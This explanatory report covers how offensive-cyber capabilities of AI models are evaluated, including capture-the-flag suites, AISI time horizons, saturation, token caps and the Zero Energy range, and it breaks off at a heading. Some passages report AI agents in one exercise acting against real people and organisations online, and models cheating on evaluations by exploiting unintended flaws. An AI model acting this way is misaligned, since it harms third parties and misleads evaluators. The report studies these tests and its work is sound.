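# Cyber evaluations that keep pace with AI capability, and how to fund them

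## What cyber evaluations measure and why they run out

A cyber evaluation is a controlled test of an AI system's offensive cyber capability, meaning how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The tester gives a model a goal, a target inside a sealed environment, and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit misuse after release) to measure what the model could do if someone bypassed them. A test suite is a set of these tasks, run and scored the same way for every model. AI developers test their own models, and specialist firms and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),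 also run these tests.

### From question sets to simulated networks

The simplest format is a list of multiple-choice or short-answer questions about computer security, which a program can mark in bulk. It measures knowledge, so a model can do well without being able to break into anything.

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model passes by exploiting a weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. Human hackers have long competed on the same puzzles, so evaluators have a ready supply of them and a human standard for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out their known faults. (The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) Developers use different scaffolds, so their scores are hard to compare. The model starts with the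 assurance that there is a flag to find, which a real attacker doesn't have. Solutions to many public puzzles are online, so a model may have been trained on them.

Scores on these tasks rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of experience, in 2023, and their first expert-level tasks, which typically need ten years or more, in 2025. GPT-5 scored 27% on CTF challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI figures in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI*, an Italian news article.

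A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the attacker must move between machines on a simulated network and gain privileges through many connected steps. A model that is good at single puzzles can still fail on a range. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* noted that models still struggled with such multi-stage work at the end of 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both ranges that AISI was then using to test models. Ranges are closer to real attacks than puzzles are, but most have had no defenders, so models aren't penalized for clumsy, noisy attacks.

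All these formats test the model alone. To learn how much a model helps a person, researchers run a controlled trial, called an "uplift study", in which one group works with the AI and another with ordinary tools such as a search engine. These trials need human participants, and researchers cannot easily rerun them for every new model, which is one reason evaluators rely so heavily on automated suites.

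### What decisions rest on the results

Each member of the Forum has published a frontier AI framework, a document that describes what the firm will do when a model becomes capable of severe harm. The frameworks work through thresholds. A threshold could be an amount of training computation, which is easy to measure and a poor guide to danger. It could be an estimated probability of harm, which is closer to what matters and very hard to estimate. Most firms have settled on something in between, a description of what the model can do or help someone do. The Forum's compilation, accurate as of January 2026, comes to this in shortened form:

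| Firm | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person material help in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Compromises a well-protected corporate network from end to end; or exploits critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them; or causes widespread economic damage through scaled fraud |
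| Microsoft | High: meaningfully helps low-to-medium-skilled people mount highly disruptive attacks. Critical: helps low-skilled people exploit major vulnerabilities, or experts defeat hardened targets |
| OpenAI | High: removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Critical: develops working attacks on many hardened systems, or carries out novel attacks from start to finish, without human guidance |

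Two worries run through the table: that a model turns novices into competent attackers, and that it attacks competently with no human at all.

The Forum recommends starting with a threat model to turn a threshold into a test. The developer writes down an attack chain, the ordered stages of an attack from choosing a target to the final effect, and looks for the stages where attackers usually get stuck. One example is finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The developer then tests whether the model does such a stage significantly better than existing tools. The Forum thinks no single result is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of results would. The firms also have not agreed on what "significant" help means, or on how secure a target must be to count as well protected.

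OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how much this leaves to judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated the model Critical, its first designation at that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can either find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

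The standard suites were of little use in that decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had retired both suites it used for the High level, an internal CTF set and the public CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known browser-engine flaws into working exploits, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different published flaw that it recalled.

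The assessment relied more on tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised. The experts could step in for safety and to validate results, but could not give the model ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely deployed browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the production version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported zero-day attacks by Astra on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no success against fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's suite.

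Irregular's finding may conflict with the Critical label, depending on how much protection "hardened" implies. The Forum found that term, among others, unsettled. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided on the label. If it erred, it was on the side of caution. The label led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and to open the model's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first. The public version refuses requests such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*.

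OpenAI also rated the later GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and released it in November only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also meet the Critical threshold, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The framework has no higher level, so the rating no longer distinguishes new flagship models from one another. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

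Governments also act on test results. NCSC New Zealand issued guidance, *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, in response to results that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that, after two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that the statement cites no specific secret sources, so outsiders cannot tell how much it relies on tests and how much on observed attacks.

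### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly every task, so it can no longer rank them or show further gains. Suppose model A solves 98 of 100 tasks and model B, which is far stronger, solves 99. Their scores differ by only one task, which doesn't reflect the difference in their abilities.

Chance alone can hide the difference. If A has a 98% chance of solving each task and B has a 99% chance, A will tie or beat B in about two out of five fresh runs of the suite. A single faulty, unsolvable task would also keep B from scoring above 99.

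More runs would solve that problem but leave a worse one. Even if the testers were certain that B was one point better, they would not know how much more capable it was. Suppose they now write 100 harder tasks, and A solves 10 while B solves 70. That gap existed all along, but the old suite had no tasks hard enough to reveal it.

Irregular's tests of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are close to a real example of this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for Astra and 94% for Sol on simulated network attacks from its set of short tasks. On the firm's harder suite of 226 challenges, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. On the short tasks that involved evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. That near-tie is more informative than one near 100% would be, because both models had plenty of room to score higher.

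Public cyber tests have been saturating in this way. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director Chris Meserole (2026) noted that Mythos Preview had completed every task in Cybench, a widely used public suite, and that many others were close to saturation. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, which describes evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" as saturated within months. It also reports a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, that his firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark in four weeks. Slater sells AI-driven attack testing, so he has some interest in making the claim, but it fits the other evidence.

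Saturation also makes it harder to judge how fast models are improving. Meserole argued that the 2026 models were on trend and should have surprised nobody. Part of his evidence was a programming test on which researchers had forecast a score of 87% for early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview then reached 93%. That is six points above the forecast, but it also means the model failed 7% of the tasks when the forecast implied 13%. This close to 100%, a large improvement and an ordinary one produce similar scores. His other evidence, two years of AI systems finding flaws in real software, does not have this weakness.

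A saturated suite can still confirm that a model has reached the level of its hardest tasks, and a low score would still be reassuring. But before releasing a model with lighter safeguards, a developer needs evidence that the model falls short of some higher level of capability, which a saturated suite cannot provide.

### Three ways a test can keep pace

Adding harder tasks lets an evaluation separate strong systems again, and the results stay comparable with older ones if testers keep some of the old tasks. In the first of two contests that Palisade Research ran in 2025 between AI agents and human teams, four AI entrants each solved 19 of 20 puzzles and so could not be ranked by score. The second had 62 puzzles, many of which required interacting with outside machines, and the best AI entrant solved 20, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.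 But harder tasks take expert time to build and may achieve very little. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, and OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

Another approach is to replace the percentage with a score that has no ceiling. One such score is cost, since two models that solve every task may still differ greatly in what they spend. Irregular put Astra's cost per success at about a third of Sol's. Another is the number of new flaws a model finds in real software. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. But low cost on easy tasks is weak evidence about harder ones, and a count of flaws depends on how long anyone searched and how many were left, so the next model is tested on a browser that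 its predecessor helped repair. AISI has used a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The scale has no upper limit, but the available tasks only go up to a certain length, and the estimate became unreliable once models solved nearly all of the longest ones, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) explained.

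The last option is for testers to guard the network with an AI defender and upgrade it as models advance, which makes the task harder without anyone having to write a new one. This also adds the opposition that most ranges lack, and AISI was building evaluations with active defences by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But the score then measures the attacker only relative to the defender. If an attacker wins half its matches in January and its successor wins half in June against a much better defender, the win rate stays the same although both sides are stronger. Testers would have to keep the January defender and run the June attacker against it to measure the attacker's improvement.

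### Capability and use

These evaluations measure what a model can do in a test, which may be more or less than what attackers actually do with it.

A very capable model may see little criminal use. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, after models solved its hardest range, AISI listed the remaining obstacles to a real attack: released models carry safeguards and monitoring, and an attacker would have to gain initial access to the network and then avoid or outpace its defenders. A model with middling scores may still do real damage. Meserole described fairly unsophisticated criminals who already profit from developing and selling AI-generated ransomware, and malware that called on general-purpose models to write malicious functions as it ran. He also described groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea using AI agents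 at stages from reconnaissance to data theft.

No suite of tasks, however hard, could have revealed any of this. The evaluator picks the target, supplies the tools and pays the bill, while real attackers make those choices themselves based on money, skill and risk, which the test leaves out. Learning about those choices requires threat intelligence, which is evidence about who attacks, with what tools and by what methods, such as security firms' records of the break-ins they investigate.

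Evaluators also need threat intelligence, because a threat model based on guesses about attackers will lead them to test the wrong bottlenecks. The Forum wants firms to keep revising their threat models as new intelligence comes in. This could help fill a gap in the frameworks, which the Forum says mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for expert, well-funded groups. According to Meserole's testimony, state-linked groups are already using these systems. But threat intelligence covers only attacks that somebody noticed, carried out with models that attackers could already get, so capability tests are the only direct evidence about a model still awaiting release.

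## A fixed task suite: the UK AI Security Institute's time-horizon tests

AISI estimates its time horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a fixed set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks involve skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The full suite has 96 tasks, of which AISI uses 70 for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups those 70 by the expertise they require: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 need an expert with at least ten.

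### From success rates to a horizon

AISI first assigns each task a length, the time a cyber expert would take to complete it. According to its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on all the tasks and records how often the model succeeds. It uses those success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

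Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. This means it would pass 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model gets the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model itself may take more or less than 16 minutes.

The usual way to get from success rates to a horizon is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

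P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means choosing the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β).

If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the curve predicts 50% success on a one-hour task, 73% on a half-hour task and 88% on a 15-minute task, and the 80% horizon is 23 minutes. If β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still an hour, but the 80% horizon drops to about 9 minutes. So the 80% horizon depends on how consistently a model succeeds at shorter tasks, as well as on its 50% horizon.

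AISI doesn't say in the May post whether it uses this curve, only that it calculates success rates across the suite and estimates the horizon from them. It probably uses something close to it, because its Trends Report credits the method to METR, a research non-profit that fits a logistic curve to estimate time horizons for software tasks. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, borrows the same method for cyber tasks and fits curves from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that uses logistic curves to relate a test-taker's ability to a question's difficulty.

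The tests use the time a task takes people as a rough measure of its difficulty for AI models. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date, which gives a doubling time. The exponential is a modelling assumption. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, compared three shapes on its own data. A straight line fitted badly (R² of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect fit). An exponential scored 0.87, and a hyperbola, which speeds up until it reaches infinity at a finite date, scored 0.82. The gap between those two is small, so it is hard to tell from this kind of data whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking.

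### The trend and its errors

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

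Some of the change in AISI's estimate between November and February probably comes from leaving out the slower early years, so it doesn't show that the pace of progress nearly doubled in that time. The eight-month figure in the Trends Report, which AISI described as an upper bound, drew on models going back to early 2023, when the 50% horizon was under ten minutes. By mid-2025 it was over an hour. The February estimate starts only in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar difference in its own study with ten security experts, with a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

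The trend is also based on few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that no single model drives the result. This check cannot detect an error that affects all the models, such as wrong task times. If every estimated time were twice the true time, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would not change. If only the long tasks had inflated times, the later models' horizons would be overstated and progress would look faster than it was. This second error is harder to rule out because AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks.

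Other groups' doubling times are close to AISI's. AISI calculates that METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Peters found about 5 months on cyber tasks. But the horizons differ widely: Peters put the best models of June 2025 at 6 minutes for 50% success, while AISI had them at over an hour by the middle of that year. Peters used five other benchmarks and gave models a single attempt at each task, which may explain some of the gap. A tenfold difference in horizons alongside similar growth rates suggests that the doubling time is the more trustworthy number, and that an hour on one suite can't be compared directly with an hour on another. All these studies use METR's method and would share its faults, so their agreement on growth is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent.

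### Six long tasks

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

Estimating a horizon requires some failures, because they show the task length at which a model's success starts to fall. If a model passes everything, raising h always makes the results more likely under the logistic formula, so the fit has no finite answer. Mythos Preview was close to passing everything, and any failures it had were on shorter tasks, which reveal little about where its success would start to fall.

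The problem is visible in the error bars, which AISI computes with a bootstrap. It redraws the tasks and runs at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon for each draw. GPT-5.5 had a perfect record on all but one of the long tasks. In a simple bootstrap, that task would be missing from about 37% of the draws, leaving GPT-5.5 with no failures on long tasks and a much higher estimated horizon. This is consistent with the very large upper error bars AISI reports for both models.

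Six tasks are also a small sample of the long cyber tasks AISI could have chosen. If a model can reliably do 80% of tasks of this length and always fails the other 20%, it would complete all six tasks in a random sample about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). A model that can do only 61% of such tasks would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. So Mythos Preview's record is good evidence that it can do many day-long tasks of this kind, but it doesn't establish an 80% horizon of 12 hours.

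The suite remained useful for weaker models. AISI used it to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A suite that can no longer measure the frontier can therefore still show how soon similar capability becomes available without safeguards, but only for a few more months if the gap stays this short.

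### The token cap

AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates horizons. The cap makes results comparable over time. If a 2024 model had 2.5 million tokens and a 2026 model had 50 million, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from the model. Without the cap, the latest models also succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

The drawback is that the horizon understates what models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute and Irregular ran with much larger budgets, on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each turn being one step of the model's working loop. Both used tools that compressed the record of earlier work to fit the model's limited memory. In earlier testing, older models had mostly levelled off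 quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models kept improving and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A tester who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the cap probably leads testers to underestimate the growth in capability as well as its level.

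AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern held, gaining another 25 points, to reach 55%, would again take 25 times the budget, or 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that METR's results suggest the same scaling may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

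Individual runs were still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 on average for easy challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $9,600 per model. Longer tests cost more. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solve. A government institute can afford this, but repeated runs of nearly two days each are awkward when a developer is waiting to release a model.

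Testers can choose a token budget using the cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible stopping point for estimating what an attack would cost. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, since a late, expensive success still counts for the attacker.

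A token cap doesn't equalise cost or scaffolding, either. AISI put the price of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could buy about 70 times as many tokens from the weaker model. In work for the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, which raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points and cut the tokens needed to reach 25% success to about 13% of what an unoptimised scaffold used. Results under a fixed token cap are therefore comparable only if the scaffold is fixed too, and AISI uses a simple one for its time horizons.

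There is some evidence that the cap distorts rankings less than absolute scores. When AISI repeated its open-weight comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens each, the open models still matched the same closed ones. The capped score therefore seems defensible for tracking a trend or measuring a gap between models, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

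### How long a suite lasts

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it is easy to work out when it will reach the longest task:

useful life = doubling time × log2(longest task ÷ current horizon)

Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, and the suite's longest task takes 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, the suite would have lasted about 26 months from September 2025, until late 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every 8 months, it would have lasted 44 months. These estimates are based on AISI's figures, but AISI did not make them. The suite was in fact near its limit by May 2026, within about eight months.

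The error arose partly because Sonnet 4.5 was a poor starting point. The formula should start from the horizon of the best model at the time, and AISI later called Sonnet 4.5 "sub-cyber-frontier". But this doesn't explain the whole error. For the suite to run out in eight months at the February rate, the best model of September 2025 would have needed an 80% horizon of about 3.7 hours, 14 times that of Sonnet 4.5. In mid-2025, AISI had estimated the best models' horizon at over an hour, even at the easier 50% threshold.

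The formula also overestimates how long a suite stays useful, because testers need tasks well beyond a model's horizon to see it fail. If they need tasks four times as long as the horizon, the suite loses two doublings, and its predicted life falls from 26 months to about 16. If the best model of September 2025 also had twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the prediction falls to about 12 months. Both adjustments are guesses, though modest ones, and they close most of the gap between the prediction and what happened. The jump above the trend by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could plausibly explain the rest.

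Doubling the length of the longest task adds only one doubling time to the suite's life. Going from 12 hours to 48 would add about nine months at the February rate, and less if progress has sped up since. Each human timing of a 48-hour task would take an expert six working days, and a suite with only a handful of these tasks would have the same small-sample problem that AISI has now. A higher token budget shortens the suite's life further, because it raises the horizon without any change to the model.

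AISI does not appear to have published a newer horizon estimate. Prime minister Andy Burnham's warning about the pace of AI, around the start of December 2026, still drew on AISI's earlier findings, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Those findings were that the horizon had been doubling every eight months, that by February it was doubling in under five, and that later models were improving faster still. A commentator quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* credited AISI with a four-month doubling time for cyber, but AISI calculated the only four-month figure in its May post from METR's software results.

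The institute's ranges could in principle supply the missing long tasks, but AISI said in May that it had left them out of the horizon estimates because it had only two ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it has since built a series of harder ones.

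## Simulated networks: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI began building ranges because puzzles leave out much of what makes an intrusion hard. Ghanem (2025) listed the gaps in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's early designs. Most puzzles run only on Linux, so they miss the Windows machines that many companies use. Their few computers can usually all connect to one another, and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. They also contain few false leads, whereas attacking a company takes a lot of exploring and backtracking. Ghanem thought this work was too boring for human competitors but probably a real bottleneck for attackers, and so worth measuring.

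### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model starts already inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model explores the network, exploits weaknesses, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. Like most ranges, The Last Ones has no defenders.

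AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps but never solving the full range. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

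The rise from three solves to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and solved nine of their 20 attempts between them, the newer one would solve at least six about 18% of the time.

Long attack chains also magnify small gains in reliability. Suppose every step had the same chance of success and a single failure ended the attempt. A model would then need to be 96.3% reliable at each step to finish all 32 steps 30% of the time, and 98.4% reliable to finish 60% of the time, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the solve rate. The real steps are not equally hard, however. Under these assumptions, the April version of Mythos Preview would have averaged about 18 steps, but it averaged 22, so its failures probably came later in the chain than they would if every step were equally hard.

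Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but it was solved later. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts in May. AISI cautioned that the April failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty, so five steps on one range can't be compared with five on another.

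### Scoring by steps

If AISI had scored The Last Ones as pass or fail, it would have learned almost nothing from the range until April 2026. Eight of the nine models in its results chart, which runs from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, would have scored zero.

To score by steps, the builder writes down the route the attacker is supposed to take, divides it into stages, and records how far each attempt gets. The 32 steps of The Last Ones are grouped into nine milestones. Ghanem described measuring this progress either with fixed checkpoints along the route or with an automatic grader that reads the log of an attempt and summarises where the model got stuck. The grader is useful when there are hundreds or thousands of logs.

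Step scoring extends a range's useful life mainly by letting it begin earlier, because the builder can make the range far too hard for existing models to finish and still learn from their failures. It adds much less time at the end, because a model that finishes the range every time also completes every step.

In between, step counts and solve counts can lead a tester to different conclusions. Three of Mythos Preview's April attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of the gap between the two models therefore came from the three completed attempts. A tester who looked only at average steps would have seen a moderate improvement and missed the more important change, which was that a model could now finish.

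Testers can use the same scale for somewhat more capable models by setting a smaller token budget, as AISI does for its time horizons. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a lower limit would leave room to measure its successor.

### Doing Life

AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) when building its later, harder ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Less is public about another AISI range, Doing Life. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a Chaos Labs blog post, says AISI compared two versions of Doing Life in a July exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) doesn't name the range and describes the exercise as a comparison of an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

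There appears to be no public solve rate for either version. The exercise would have been a poor source for one anyway, because AISI terminated all the runs after some agents acted against real people and organisations online. In several runs, a configuration error had marked the intended entry point as out of bounds, so a failure there could reflect the instructions as much as the model. Chaos Labs reports that one run by Anthropic's Mythos 5 lasted over 30 hours and that the model could not find a route into the simulated target. This suggests that the range was hard, but a single run is weak evidence.

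AISI responded in part by adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Those checks suit a range like The Last Ones, where the builders know the answer, but they are much harder to apply to Zero Energy.

### A network with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. SpecterOps also designed and built the institute's earlier ranges, according to an AISI testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

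Help Net Security gives the fullest account of the design. The network has three separate Active Directory forests, for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained set of them, so an attacker who controls one forest doesn't normally control the others. The protections include single sign-on, a workstation reserved for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on individual machines.

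The model starts on a machine with access to the network but has no login details for it. Its goal is to recover the password hash of the administrator account in the research domain. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an attacker can often use the hash in place of the password. AISI gave the models this goal and no hints.

In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders deliberately left weaknesses that formed a route to the goal, but they planted no route in Zero Energy. The NCSC's review did not find a complete route either, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. This is closer to a real attacker's position, since companies don't design their networks to be breakable.

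The drawback is that failures become hard to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through. A single success removes that doubt, and it makes the failures of other models informative too. In this case the successes came at once:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
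| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Mathur reported that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve 12 out of 12 about one time in 20, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so its models went from being unable to solve the range to solving it routinely in about two months.

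AISI was also struck by how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and knowledge of operating system internals. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The range itself may explain some of the novelty, because a model has less need to do original research on a network with planted weaknesses. A close comparison with how GPT-5.6 Sol approached the same network would help separate the two explanations.

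### The router error

A program can easily check whether a model has solved Zero Energy by comparing the hash the model submits with the real one. Judging whether the model got the hash in a way that should count is harder. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

In Zero Energy, the builders had misconfigured a router, so the models could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They used this to reach protected internal services without first compromising the company's external machines. AISI's review of the range had missed the error, according to Diario TI.

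The models still had no login details and had to get through the hardened internal systems. AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", a common setup in which the tester assumes the attacker is already inside. The Last Ones starts from the same assumption, so the two ranges are still comparable despite the error. But the results don't show whether the Astra models could have entered the network from outside.

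When a range has no planted route, every successful attack exploits something the builders overlooked. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so the builders have to decide which oversights belong in the test and which spoil it. AISI's decision seems reasonable, because this error let the models skip a stage that the institute had meant to include. But the next mistake may be harder to classify, and a tester who rejects solutions for exploiting unintended flaws could exclude the skill that the range is meant to measure.

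### Partial credit without a route

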